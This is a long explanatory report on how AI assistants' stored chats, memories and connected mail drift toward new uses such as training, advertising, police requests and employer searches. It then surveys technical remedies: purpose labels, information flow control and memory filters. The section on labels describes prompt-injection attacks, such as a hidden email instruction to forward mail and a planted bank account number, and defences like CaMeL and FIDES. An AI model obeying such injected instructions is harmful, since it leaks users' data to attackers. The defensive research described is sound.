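| Meta AI | Conversations | Using health, religion, politics and other sensitive subjects |
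| ChatGPT (Free and Go) | The current chat, plus past chats and memory if the user allows it | Showing ads beside chats about health or politics |
| Google Search with connected apps | Summaries, excerpts and inferences from Gmail and Photos | Using health, race, religion or sexual orientation |
| Gemini app | Nothing declared | Using chats |
| Muse | Nothing declared | Using conversations or the data on the user's virtual machine |

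### Model training

Until August 2025, Anthropic generally did not train its models on consumers' chats. It then asked users of its assistant, Claude, whether to allow this, with the permission switch on by default. Leaving it on also let the company keep new chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. The training data excluded raw content that Claude fetched through connectors, unless the user copied it into the conversation.

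Google allows itself broader use of connected data. In the April 2026 version of its help page, Google says it does not train models directly on an inbox connected to Search, but does train them on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Search produces while answering questions. A summary of a short email may reproduce the whole email. Human reviewers read some of this material, though Google says it first takes steps to reduce the personal information in it. Google also advises people not to connect apps that hold anything they would not want used for training. That advice is hard to follow with a mailbox because people can't control what others send them.

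On 4 December 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission disclosed that several companies had planned to go further and train their models on data extracted from private message services through agents or similar tools (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). After weeks of talks, the regulator obtained "clear commitments" from those companies that they would not train on private communications. The commission leads on enforcing the GDPR against many of the largest technology companies, which have their European headquarters in Ireland. In September it had said it expected more cases involving AI agents, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*.

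The commission called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said it does not comply with the GDPR. It was particularly concerned about people like the woman's brother, who write to someone with an agent and probably don't know that the agent can read their messages. It promised to check that the companies keep their word and to take further action if necessary.

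The commission has achieved less on health records and other specially protected data. It told the companies that they may train on such data only in full compliance with the GDPR. Several have promised not to use it, and talks continue. The commission also reminded people that they can opt out of model training. Its statement covers only training, so it does not settle whether companies may use the same messages for advertising. The commission said it would keep examining other uses with regulators elsewhere in Europe.

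The commission didn't name the companies or publish their commitments, so outsiders can't easily tell if one of them breaks its promise. Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* describes the pledge as covering Europe, so people elsewhere may get no protection from it. The commission's reference to data "extracted" from message services suggests that a summary of a message counts as a private communication. If summaries don't count, a company could keep its promise and still train on most of the messages' content.

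### Courts and police

A copyright lawsuit forced OpenAI to keep most users' chats that it would normally have deleted for more than four months. The New York Times and other publishers are suing the company for training on their articles, and they argued that deleted chats might contain evidence of copying. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. Her order covered chats that users had deleted and temporary chats, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days. It did not cover Enterprise customers.

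One user objected that the order amounted to mass surveillance. Wang answered that it only required a private company to keep certain data for the limited purpose of a lawsuit. She was right that nobody was searching the chats for suspects. But the order preserved a conversation that a woman had deleted about her epilepsy, and left it available for others to request, even though she had no part in the dispute over newspaper articles. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

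Police can also ask for particular users' records. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known American warrant for ChatGPT data. An undercover agent investigating a child abuse website learned that its suspected administrator used ChatGPT, and the administrator shared some of his prompts. The government then asked OpenAI for information about whoever had entered them. Investigators usually request the records of a suspect they have already identified, but here they used the prompts to look for the user. A provider can answer such a request only if it stores everyone's conversations centrally.

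The published numbers of government requests for user data are small. Forbes cited OpenAI's figures for the second half of 2024, when governments asked for user data 71 times and the company disclosed information about 132 accounts. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users at the time, or roughly four million for each request. Those figures are two years old, and OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) gives a weekly audience of 1.2 billion. The request counts also leave out chats that police read on a seized phone or laptop. In February 2026 the federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled that legal privilege did not protect documents that Bradley Heppner, a financier facing fraud charges, had prepared with Claude to work out his defence.

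Providers sometimes report users to the police without being asked. In August 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it sends conversations to human reviewers if its systems detect a user planning to harm others, and that it may tell the police if the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

In February 2026 a shooter killed people in an attack on a home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account the previous June over violent conversations, and that staff had debated whether to warn the Canadian police. The company had decided that the case did not meet its threshold for referring users to the police. Under pressure from the Canadian government, it lowered the threshold and said it would now refer such an account.

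It is hard to object to that decision after the deaths, but the company now watches conversations partly on behalf of the police, which is a different activity from answering questions. A lower threshold will also mean referring more people who were writing fiction or venting. If OpenAI wrongly referred only one in a million of its weekly users, the police would receive 1,200 mistaken reports.

### Employers

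Employers usually decide how long to keep a workplace assistant's records and who may search them. Microsoft stores employees' prompts to Microsoft 365 Copilot and the replies in their company mailboxes, where authorised staff can search them with the same tools they use to find emails for a lawsuit. Another Microsoft product can scan the prompts for breaches of company policy. OpenAI lets businesses export employees' conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise to similar tools.

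Employers have good reasons to keep some assistant data. A company in a lawsuit must preserve relevant documents, and a bank may have to keep records of business communications. But people also tell a work assistant things that have little to do with work. Suppose an employee asks hers to move a meeting because she is seeing her neurologist. A manager investigating her absences could find that request a year later. If the company had placed a legal hold on her mailbox, deleting the chat would not have removed the stored copy.

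The software allows these searches, but there is little public evidence of how often employers search assistant records for purposes other than lawsuits and security. A car insurer's use of an assistant's memories seems even more remote and is hypothetical for now.

### Agents and the conditions for drift

Most assistants keep chats and memories in central stores under each user's account, whereas Singapore's tracing app kept contact records on people's phones until the health ministry collected them. An assistant's model could instead run on the user's own device, or on sealed cloud hardware that the provider can't look into, which would leave the company with much less to reuse or hand over. Operators of number plate cameras don't have this option, because they need the readings to do their job.

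Stored chats are easier to reanalyze than the data in any of the older systems. Danish police still had to collect the cigarette butts even with a better DNA test, whereas a company can have a language model reread its stored chats with a new question, such as which users seem worried about money.

The law mostly makes it easy to put assistant data to new uses. Police can obtain assistant records under their ordinary powers, and providers have no equivalent of the German provision that protects toll data from every other statute. Companies also write their own terms, so neither Meta nor Google had to win a vote. Meta started its new use of chats only eleven weeks after announcing it. In Europe, though, a regulator can intervene before a use begins, as the Irish case shows.

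Commercial reuse and state surveillance differ most in what the operator gains. Advertising pays for free plans and training data improve the product, so providers have an ongoing reason to propose both. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a newer advertising test in which people who click an ad can talk to an agent sponsored by the advertiser. Giving records to the police earns a provider nothing and may frighten customers. OpenAI fought the preservation order in court. In this respect it is closer to Toll Collect than to Flock, but it can't refuse a valid warrant, and a crisis can lead it to change its own rules within weeks, as happened after Tumbler Ridge.

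People can also leave an agent or never connect a mailbox to it, whereas Americans can hardly do without a Social Security number. Competition gives companies some reason to worry about losing users. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads and bought Super Bowl commercials mocking advertising in chatbots. It left room to change the policy, saying it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider. Anthropic had also changed its training policy six months earlier, which suggests that competition restrains the uses customers notice, such as ads, more than less visible ones.

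Leaving an agent becomes harder as it stores more information about the user. A user who switches after three years may lose everything the old agent held about her work, family and health. Employees often can't choose their assistant at all. The agent may also hold information about people who never joined the service, such as the user's brother, and they can't withdraw by switching.

### For and against predicting drift

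People who predicted drift have a good record so far. In November 2024 Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* described chatbots becoming the advertising industry's next home as a growing possibility, and OpenAI began testing advertising 15 months later. The drift has also reached companies that started from different positions. Google sold advertising but had promised to keep email out of it, while OpenAI was funded mainly by subscriptions and investment. The Irish disclosure may be the best evidence, because several companies planned to train on private messages in the region where the legal risk was highest. Good intentions are therefore unlikely to stop them where the law is weaker.

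One argument against applying the historical pattern to assistants is that, as with older systems, nobody counts the new uses that never happened. Journalists report the clauses that change in a privacy policy and ignore the rest. Google stopped scanning Gmail for ads in 2017 and kept to that for about nine years, which shows that companies can give up a profitable use for a long time. The Irish regulator blocked the training plans within weeks. Not every new use is function creep, either. OpenAI announced its ads, labels them and lets people turn off personalisation, so users have a fair chance to object.

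There are strong reasons to doubt predictions of mass police surveillance. Police have long used warrants routinely to obtain one person's records, and there is no public evidence that they search assistant memories in bulk, as they search Flock's cameras. Bulk searches would probably require a new law or a much worse crisis than Tumbler Ridge, and the providers would have reason to resist them.

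It is a weaker reply to predictions of commercial reuse, because the same company holds the data, profits from the new use and writes the rule against it. Google's restraint ended about nine months after it launched Personal Intelligence, which had already given its search engine another use for users' email. OpenAI still does not list connected apps among its advertising signals. If that remains true several years from now, when far more people have linked their mailboxes to ChatGPT, the sceptics will have a much better case.

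## Attaching purposes to data and checking each use

A permission scope limits which emails an agent may read, but not why it may read them. Computer scientists have worked on this problem for more than twenty years. Their usual approach is to store a list of permitted purposes with each piece of data and have software check every request against the list. If this worked perfectly, an advertising system could never obtain a diagnosis that an agent had saved for booking appointments.

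### Hippocratic databases

*Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed databases that protect personal information as doctors promise to protect their patients' secrets. Its ten principles draw on existing privacy laws and guidelines, including the OECD's. The database must store the purposes of collection with the data, get the person's consent to those purposes, run only queries that fit them, and delete the data once those purposes are fulfilled. People must also be able to verify that the database does all this.

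Their example is an online bookshop. Alice wants it to forget her once she has her books, so her records list a single purpose, "purchase". Bob likes recommendations, so his records list "purchase", "registration" and "recommendations". Anyone who wants data sends a query and states its purpose. The database checks whether that person may make queries for the stated purpose and whether the purpose covers the fields requested. The shipping department, for example, can see addresses but not credit card numbers. While the query runs, the database also hides every record that doesn't list the query's purpose, so a recommendations query finds Bob's books but not Alice's.

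This last check takes almost no computing time, because each purpose can be one bit in a binary number. Suppose "purchase" is 001, "registration" is 010 and "recommendations" is 100. Alice's record carries 001 and Bob's carries 111. When a query for recommendations runs, the database compares each record's number with 100 and keeps a 1 only where both numbers have a 1. Alice's record gives 000, so it stays hidden, and Bob's gives 100, so the query can read it.

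The purposes also determine when the database deletes a record. The shop keeps purchase data for one month and recommendations data for ten years, and it keeps a record with several purposes for the longest of their retention periods. Alice's order is deleted after a month and Bob's after ten years. An agent could use the same rule to delete a diagnosis once the appointment is over, whereas many current agents delete whatever is oldest. Agrawal and colleagues warn that removing a record from logs and backups is much harder than removing it from the main table.

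### The purpose tree and the compliance rule

Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, arranged purposes in a tree, so that permission for a general purpose covers the more specific ones below it. A small tree for an AI agent might look like this:

- General
  - Care
    - Booking
    - Reminders
  - Travel
    - Tickets
    - Hotels
  - Marketing
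    - Advertising
    - Profiling

Each record has a set of allowed purposes, *A*, and a set of prohibited purposes, *P*. The software expands both sets before it checks a request. *A*↓ contains every purpose in *A* and everything below it in the tree. *P*↕ contains every purpose in *P*, everything below it and everything above it. A request with declared purpose *p* complies if and only if

*p* ∈ *A*↓ and *p* ∉ *P*↕.

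For the woman with epilepsy, suppose the agent's record of her appointment has *A* = {Care} and *P* = {Marketing}. Then *A*↓ is {Care, Booking, Reminders} and *P*↕ is {Marketing, Advertising, Profiling, General}. Three programs request the record.

| Program | Declared purpose | In *A*↓? | In *P*↕? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Booking | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Travel booker | Hotels | No | No | Refused |
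| Advertising system | Advertising | No | Yes | Refused |

The software refuses the travel booker only because nobody has given the booker permission. If the woman wants help finding a hotel near the clinic, she can add Travel to the allowed set. Even if she added General, which would put the whole tree in *A*↓, the advertising system would still not get the record, because a prohibition overrides a permission.

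A prohibition on one purpose also covers any broader purpose that includes it, so a program can't get around the prohibition by stating a vague purpose. The software refuses a request for "General", for example, because it might include marketing. Companies' privacy policies often state purposes about that broadly, and under this rule a program couldn't use such a statement to obtain the record.

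Labelling every email by hand would be impractical, so in this system a label on a mailbox also covers the messages inside it. An administrator can make the label "strong", which stops a label on a single message from overriding it. Labels don't extend through links, so if a calendar entry links to a referral letter stored elsewhere, the letter needs its own label.

### Declared purposes and real ones

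These checks work only if the declared purpose is the real one. In the system that Byun and colleagues designed, people state their purpose and the software checks whether their job entitles them to it. An administrator can add conditions, such as letting only the marketing staff who send service updates declare that purpose, and only between nine and five. But a member of that team can declare "service update" during those hours and then use the addresses for something else. Police officers searching Flock's number plate network could likewise type "investigation" as the reason for any search.

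Agrawal and colleagues foresaw this problem. In their example, Mallory works in the bookshop's customer service department and wants to steal customers' email addresses. Her department needs addresses to answer questions about orders, so her query passes the first two checks if she declares its purpose as "purchase". The last defence is a program that compares each query with earlier ones. If customer service normally looks up fewer than 1,000 records a day, a request for every customer's address stands out.

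This may catch someone stealing data, but it is a poor defence against function creep. If a company's advertising system starts reading appointment records a few at a time, every day, those queries become part of the normal pattern, and later ones like them will look ordinary.

An agent also makes it harder to check a purpose by the requester's job. A hospital can tell a receptionist from a researcher, but a single agent might book an appointment, compare insurance and recommend products within one conversation. If its role is "assistant", that role probably covers all three purposes. Developers could give the scheduler, the travel booker and the advertising system separate identities to show which program made a request, but they would still have to decide what each program may do with the data it receives.

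*Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies* (2013) identifies a deeper problem in most earlier research, which had treated purposes as "opaque labels with little or no semantics". With such labels, software can check whether the string "Booking" matches another string, but not whether reading ten years of email counts as booking.

### Judging a purpose by the plan

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, tried to define "purpose" precisely. They consider an action to be for a purpose if someone chooses it while planning to achieve that purpose. An auditor can't observe the planning, but can ask whether the logged actions could have come from a plan that best serves the permitted purpose.

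To answer this, the auditor builds a model of the situation. The model lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to a particular new state. A number called a reward measures how well each action serves the purpose. The best plan has the highest expected value of

ρ₀ + γρ₁ + γ²ρ₂ + …

where ρ*ᵢ* is the reward at step *i* and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The plan must also contain no redundant steps, meaning steps that someone could drop without losing any reward.

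In their main example, a hospital doctor also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays, and the rules let the doctor send out patients' records only for treatment. The doctor takes an X-ray, which has a 0.9 probability of being clear enough for an immediate diagnosis. Otherwise the doctor has to send it to the private practice, whose test succeeds 80% of the time. A diagnosis has a reward of 12.

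Suppose γ is 0.9. If the X-ray is clear, an immediate diagnosis is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Sending the X-ray to the practice first delays the diagnosis by a step and reduces its value to 0.81 × 12 = 9.72. No best plan for treatment includes sending a clear X-ray to the practice, so a log showing that the doctor did so proves a violation.

If the X-ray was unclear, sending it was the best plan both for treatment and for making money. The log would be the same either way, so the doctor has what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability". They consider it practically impossible to prove that someone used data only for a permitted purpose, because some other purpose might explain the same actions.

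A rule that forbids a purpose works the other way round. Under a ban on using records for profit, the auditor can conclude that the doctor obeyed if the doctor's actions make no sense as a plan for profit. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell whether the doctor obeyed.

Suppose an auditor examines the log of the woman's agent. It opened the referral letter, checked her calendar, booked the appointment and then sent her diagnosis to a service that ranks advertisements. That last step contributed nothing to the booking, so it can't have been for that purpose. But if the agent searched her mailbox for "neurologist" and saved "has epilepsy" to make rebooking easier, both steps served the booking and would also have helped to build an advertising profile, so the auditor couldn't prove from that log which purpose they were for. Function creep will often look like this at first, because the company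 collects the data for a good reason and finds the other use months later, in a system that the log doesn't cover.

The method also assumes that people and programs plan perfectly. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which GPT-4o listed all the channels in a Slack workspace, although the user had already named the one it needed. A strict auditor would treat this as evidence of another purpose, when it was probably a mistake. The false alarm would still be useful, since an agent that reads things it doesn't need should be fixed anyway.

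Decisions that a company makes before anyone touches the data are harder to handle. Tschantz and colleagues imagine that Yahoo, which had promised not to contact children for marketing, renames its games site to make it easier to market, then tells all its users, including children, about the new address. They argue that the notice is for customer service, because Yahoo has already made the marketing decision and users need to know where the site went. That seems right for a change of address. But a company could redesign its agent around advertising and then use the same reasoning to describe every later use of data as simply running the product.

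They also suggest removing the conflict of interest, for example by banning doctors from referring patients to their own practices or by requiring a second opinion. A company that runs an agent could similarly keep staff who profit from advertising out of decisions about what the agent reads and remembers.

Any audit of this kind needs detailed logs, and a log of why an agent opened each letter would contain the woman's diagnosis. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop in Valencia where thirty experts discussed this problem. They warn that audit records can become a form of surveillance, and that others with access may put the records to new uses. Their suggestions include restricting who can see incident records and setting different retention periods for routine data and for evidence that regulators need.

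### Labels that follow the data

Even a properly performed check at the database stops protecting a letter once the agent reads it and copies the diagnosis elsewhere. Information flow control attaches labels to data and to everything computed from it, so software can block a forbidden transfer later.

Researchers have recently built this into AI agents, mainly to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, an email might contain an instruction to send the latest message in the mailbox to the attacker. These systems use a confidentiality label to record who may read the data, and an integrity label to record whether the data are trustworthy enough to influence what the agent does.

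CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two language models. A privileged model sees the user's request and turns it into a program (Girrens and Wang, *SPA*, 2026). A quarantined model reads untrusted material such as emails but can't change that program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and the software checks this record against a tool's rules before the agent uses the tool.

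To book the appointment, the privileged model might write a program that finds the referral letter, has the quarantined model extract the clinic's address, and contacts the clinic. If the letter contained a hidden instruction to forward it elsewhere, that instruction would never reach the model that wrote the program. If the rules allowed only the woman and her clinic to receive the diagnosis, an attempt to send it to an advertising service would fail. The protection depends on someone writing correct rules for every tool.

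FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses a similar division but lets the main model plan as it goes. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the shared idea of two models to a 2023 proposal by Willison. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than anything the main model has read so far, FIDES hides the data behind a name such as "email 1". The main model can pass "email 1" to another tool without reading the data, or have an isolated model answer a limited question about it.

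Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks with attacks hidden in the data the agents read. Without a defence, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. When the software enforced rules based on the labels, no real attack succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The table shows how many tasks each completed without attacks.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
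|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the checks cut the ordinary agent's success from about 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to only 50%. Success fell sharply in banking because many tasks there required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

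Those models are now old, but enforcing rules still reduces task completion in later work. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which also used GPT-4o, compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo with the benchmark's own defence switched on. Agents completed 83.7% of tasks with that defence alone, 62.5% when rules based on where data came from were added, and 33.2% when the FIDES rules were added instead. Much of the drop therefore depends on which rules are enforced.

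Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, is the most relevant to persistent memory because its labels last from one request to the next. In their example, an agent saves an invoice's details on Monday, including a bank account number planted by an attacker, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice. SPA stores the invoice with its label. When the user asks for payment, the planning model receives only a short description of the store's contents, and the software retrieves the invoice with its label. Attacks succeeded in 0.2% of tests that covered several requests. Enforcing the labels also cut task success from 62.5% to 35.3%.

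The same design could limit how an agent uses a diagnosis it has saved. If the entry were labeled "booking only", an agent comparing car insurance six months later might see that a health note existed, but the software would block it from sending the note's contents to an insurer's website. The note's visible description would have to be vague, because "epilepsy letter" would reveal the diagnosis.

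Some tracking can be exact. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a database that works out which records contributed to each result and blocks any result that breaks a rule, without relying on a language model's judgement. This suits calendar entries and payments, but it does not by itself cover cases where a language model reads and rewrites the records.

These tests are good evidence that software can carry labels through an agent's work. But they all measured defences against outside attackers, so they provide little evidence about whether labels would stop a company's own advertising system.

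### How the allowed purposes shrink

Combining labelled data leaves fewer permitted uses. In FIDES, a confidentiality label can be a set of people. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a text made from both. The same rule works for purposes. A summary of *n* items may serve only the purposes that all of them allow:

*S* = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ

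Suppose the woman asks her agent to summarise her month, and it reads five items one after another.

| Item | Purposes it allows | Purposes left for the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Booking, reminders, travel, budgeting | Booking, reminders, travel, budgeting |
| Clinic's bill | Booking, reminders, budgeting | Booking, reminders, budgeting |
| Referral letter | Booking, reminders | Booking, reminders |
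| Pharmacy receipt | Reminders, budgeting | Reminders |
| Her brother's message | Replying to him | None |

After five items, the agent is not allowed to use the summary for anything. Suppose each item has a 90% chance of allowing a given purpose and the items are independent. The chance that a summary of *n* items still allows that purpose is 0.9^*n*, which is about 35% for ten items, 12% for twenty and 0.5% for fifty. In practice, the set of allowed purposes would shrink more slowly, since letters from the same clinic would probably allow much the same purposes, but agents routinely read far more than fifty messages.

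A company whose agent keeps refusing to use its own summaries will be tempted to label everything "General". The agent would then work well again, but the labels would protect almost nothing.

There are better remedies, though none is complete. The agent can keep the items apart and label each sentence of the summary separately. The software can also try to identify which inputs affected an answer. Costa and colleagues describe earlier work by Siddiqui and colleagues that does this, then regenerates the answer from those inputs alone so that it inherits fewer restrictions. FIDES assumes that an answer may depend on everything the model read, because nobody can trace precisely how information passes through a language model.

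A system can also relax the label when the answer contains very little information. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's reply to "yes" or "no", and its rules may then let the agent act on that reply. This works well against prompt injection, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit. It works much less well for privacy, because a yes or no can still reveal sensitive information, such as whether someone has epilepsy.

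Labels can miss information too. FIDES tracks data as they move from one place to another, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent reads the diagnosis and then visits an epilepsy charity's website, someone who sees the list of sites can guess why, even though no labelled text has moved. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such inferences because doing so would stop the agent from using almost any publicly visible tool after reading something confidential.

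### Sending a purpose with each request

Labels would be more useful if the service holding the data knew why an agent wanted the data. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent work on authorising agents, Zhou and Zhang (2026) find that the common standards, including MCP's authorisation rules, establish who is calling and grant fairly broad permissions. A request that stated its purpose could also specify that the agent wants one referral letter, to book a neurology appointment, and that its permission ends tonight.

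Several research proposals cover parts of this:

- El Helou and colleagues issue access tokens whose permissions match a description of the task.
- AIP uses signed credentials that apply only to particular tool calls.
- CAPMAS uses tokens that an agent can narrow but not widen when it passes them on. An agent with permission for booking and travel could give a hotel-booking agent permission for travel alone, and that agent couldn't get the other permission back.
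- SUDP has a separate custodian hold the user's credentials and carry out only the operation she approved.

Most of these proposals transmit a task or an operation, which is narrower than a broad permission but still doesn't state a purpose. For example, "Read the letter from the neurologist" specifies what the agent may do now, but adding "only to book this appointment" would also limit what anyone may do with the letter afterwards. Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish permission to read a document from permission to send it to someone else, and they stress that a restriction must keep its meaning as data pass from one system to another. "Care" might cover only appointments and prescriptions at a clinic, for example, but include advertisements for supplements at a wellness company.

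Suppose the woman cancels her appointment after her agent has asked another agent to find a hotel. The second agent may still be working under a permission whose purpose no longer exists. Zhou and Zhang argue that systems need to check authority again when an action takes effect, not only when someone first approves it.

A cryptographic signature can prove which program declared a purpose and that nobody altered the request on the way, but not that the declaration was honest. A signed purpose would still be valuable evidence. If a company's agent declared "booking" each time it opened a user's mailbox, and advertisements based on the user's messages appeared later, a regulator could compare the declarations with the advertisements.

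### Who controls the labels

In the bookshop example, the shop's privacy officer writes the table of purposes. In Byun and colleagues' scheme, the organisation's administrators decide which staff may declare which purpose. SPA relies on whoever deploys the agent to set its rules. These systems protect data against outsiders and disobedient employees, but not against managers who are authorised to change the rules.

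If a company adds Advertising to the allowed purposes and removes Marketing from the prohibited ones, the software will enforce the new policy just as strictly as the old one. If Google had protected Gmail with purpose labels, the labels could have kept connected mail out of personalised advertising until Google changed its privacy policy in October 2026. An engineer could then have updated the labels to match. A company can also bypass the checks. Agrawal and colleagues note that an employee with full control of the computer can open the database's files directly. Encrypting the files makes this harder, but it doesn't stop a company that holds the keys.

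Purpose labels can still make a change of use harder to miss. In a Hippocratic database, each record stores the purposes that the person agreed to, and the company keeps a log of that agreement. A new policy would apply to new data, and anyone who wanted to use the old data for advertising would have to relabel it. That could mean adding "Advertising" to millions of medical appointments and getting a manager to approve the change.

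Outsiders need their own evidence, however, because the company also controls its logs. Agrawal and colleagues suggest giving people a record of each access to their data, perhaps through an independent intermediary. They also suggest adding fictional customers to a database and watching whether anyone contacts them, which would reveal that somebody had sold the list. This can fail if none of the fictional customers fit the group whose data is stolen. Suppose a thief sells only the addresses of people who buy a certain type of book, and 1% of customers do. With 100 fictional customers who have random purchases, there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of them are on the stolen list.

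An auditor could do the same with invented accounts like those of Jarin and colleagues, by prohibiting the use of their data for marketing and then looking for advertisements about epilepsy. This could expose targeted advertising, but probably not model training.

A promise about purpose binds the company that made it only if someone else has a power that the company can't take back. For example, the woman might hold the only key to her data, so the company couldn't read the data even if its policy allowed it, or a regulator might be able to punish the company for changing the labels.

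## Keeping data separate, local or unrecorded

A company can't reuse a diagnosis that it never stored or can't read. This protects the data more reliably than a label, which the company can change at any time. Apple and Google's contact-tracing system took this approach, so there was no central list of contacts for the police to request. Agents are harder to build this way because much of their usefulness comes from what they remember, so every such design gives up some convenience.

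### Filters before storage

The simplest filter is a temporary chat, which adds nothing to memory. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer one. The user has to choose it before she starts, so it doesn't help someone who mentions her epilepsy halfway through a conversation about holidays. In August 2026 Anthropic added a setting that keeps several subjects out of Claude's memory, including health, race, religion and politics.

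In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 American adults what they would want such a filter to cover. All had at some point wanted an AI assistant to forget something, and the survey collected 179 such incidents. The researchers sorted the information into 15 categories. Some, such as health and ideological beliefs, are familiar from privacy law. Others are less obvious, including negative views of oneself, loneliness or shame, tensions with friends or colleagues, and career secrets such as looking for a new job while still employed. Claude's public list of excluded subjects doesn't name these. The survey can't show how common it is to want an assistant to forget something, because it included only people who had wanted that.

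Xu and colleagues then built a filter called FENCE. The user picks the categories to keep out of memory, and all 15 are selected by default. A small language model on the user's computer checks each message for those categories. If it finds one, FENCE excludes the whole conversation from memory and deletes it after 24 hours. The user can extend the 24 hours to three days or a week, keep the conversation but leave it out of memory, or lift the protection.

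FENCE can stop an agent from bringing up a user's diagnosis six months later while comparing car insurance, but it doesn't stop the model provider from using the conversation. FENCE sends each conversation to Google's Gemini to get an answer, and Xu and colleagues exclude model training, staff access and breaches at the provider from the threats they consider. The user therefore still has to trust the provider with everything she types.

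She also has to trust the classifier. In a test on 1,300 messages, the local model found 82% of the category labels that the researchers had assigned, and about a third of the labels it applied were wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94%, and a similar share of its labels were wrong. Suppose the woman mentions her epilepsy once in each of three conversations. A single missed mention is enough to put the diagnosis in the agent's memory. If the misses are independent, the local model will miss at least one mention 45% of the time (1 − 0.817^3), and Gemini 3.8 Flash will do so 16% of the time.

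False alarms make the agent less useful. One person who tried FENCE wanted an assistant to remember a fictional character's traumatic past, which the filter would treat as sensitive. The same person pointed out that one flagged message would make FENCE keep a whole chat out of memory, even if the chat contained months of unrelated material.

Replacing sensitive words is less drastic than excluding whole conversations. Lin and colleagues describe MemPrivacy, which finds sensitive phrases on the user's device and replaces them with placeholders, such as "medical condition 1", before the text reaches a memory in the cloud. The list linking placeholders to real values stays on the device. The company that runs the cloud memory could still guess a good deal if "medical condition 1" is stored alongside regular visits to a neurology clinic.

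Hiding values can also leave an agent with too little information to complete its task. Lin and colleagues report a test on invented cases, MemJoin, in which masking the values in an agent's retrieved memories reduced disclosures from 13.9% of cases to none but also reduced task completion from 20.2% to 5.2%. Removing only the cues linking records reduced disclosures to 5.6% of cases and kept completion at 19.2%. This suggests that designers should try removing the links between records before masking their values.

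### The FENCE trial

Fifteen people tried FENCE in video calls of about an hour. Each used an assistant with ordinary memory settings and a version that added FENCE, and about half began with FENCE. They worked through a fictional situation based on something they had once wanted an AI to forget.

| Measure | Median, ordinary settings | Median, FENCE | People who rated FENCE better |
|---|---|---|---|
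| Ease of use | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 of 15 |
| Trust in how the memory works | 3.0 | 4.0 | 10 of 15 |
| Understanding of what it keeps | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 of 15 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7 of 15 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the fourth was not. But the participants could probably tell which version the researchers had built, and they judged it after using it for a few minutes. Their ratings of how well they understood and trusted the memory don't show whether the facts stayed out of it.

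Xu and colleagues also conclude that stronger protection did not feel like a loss of useful capability. An hour is too short to establish that, because a filter's drawbacks appear weeks later, when the agent has to ask again for something it could have remembered.

The trial's best evidence is about the ordinary settings. Only three of the 15 participants found the memory page, although the researchers had asked them to deal with information they didn't want remembered. Seven asked the assistant to forget it, and two deleted the conversation. Because the sample was so small, the true share of users who would find the page could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. Even at 48%, most users would miss it, which is a good reason to set the rule before anyone discloses anything.

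### Memories divided by project or role

An agent could keep one memory for a user's health and another for her shopping. Each session would be assigned to one memory, and the software would save to and search only that memory. Since 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to create projects that each have a separate memory. Hahn and Alva (2026) argue in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* that agents need purpose limits of this kind built into their design as well as written into their contracts, including limits on which memories an agent may use and whether data may move between contexts.

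Separate memories stop the shopping agent from using a diagnosis, and no software has to recognise it as sensitive. But this works only if the information goes into the right memory. If the woman mentions her epilepsy while planning a holiday, it ends up in the travel memory.

Memories can also be divided by audience. Lin and colleagues describe a system that ties each record to the people who took part in the conversation. If the agent combines two records, only people in both audiences can see the result, and the system may discard it if the audiences don't match. This would help the woman's brother, because an agent she shares with her colleagues couldn't repeat to them what he wrote to her. The protection depends on the software correctly identifying everyone and recording where each entry came from.

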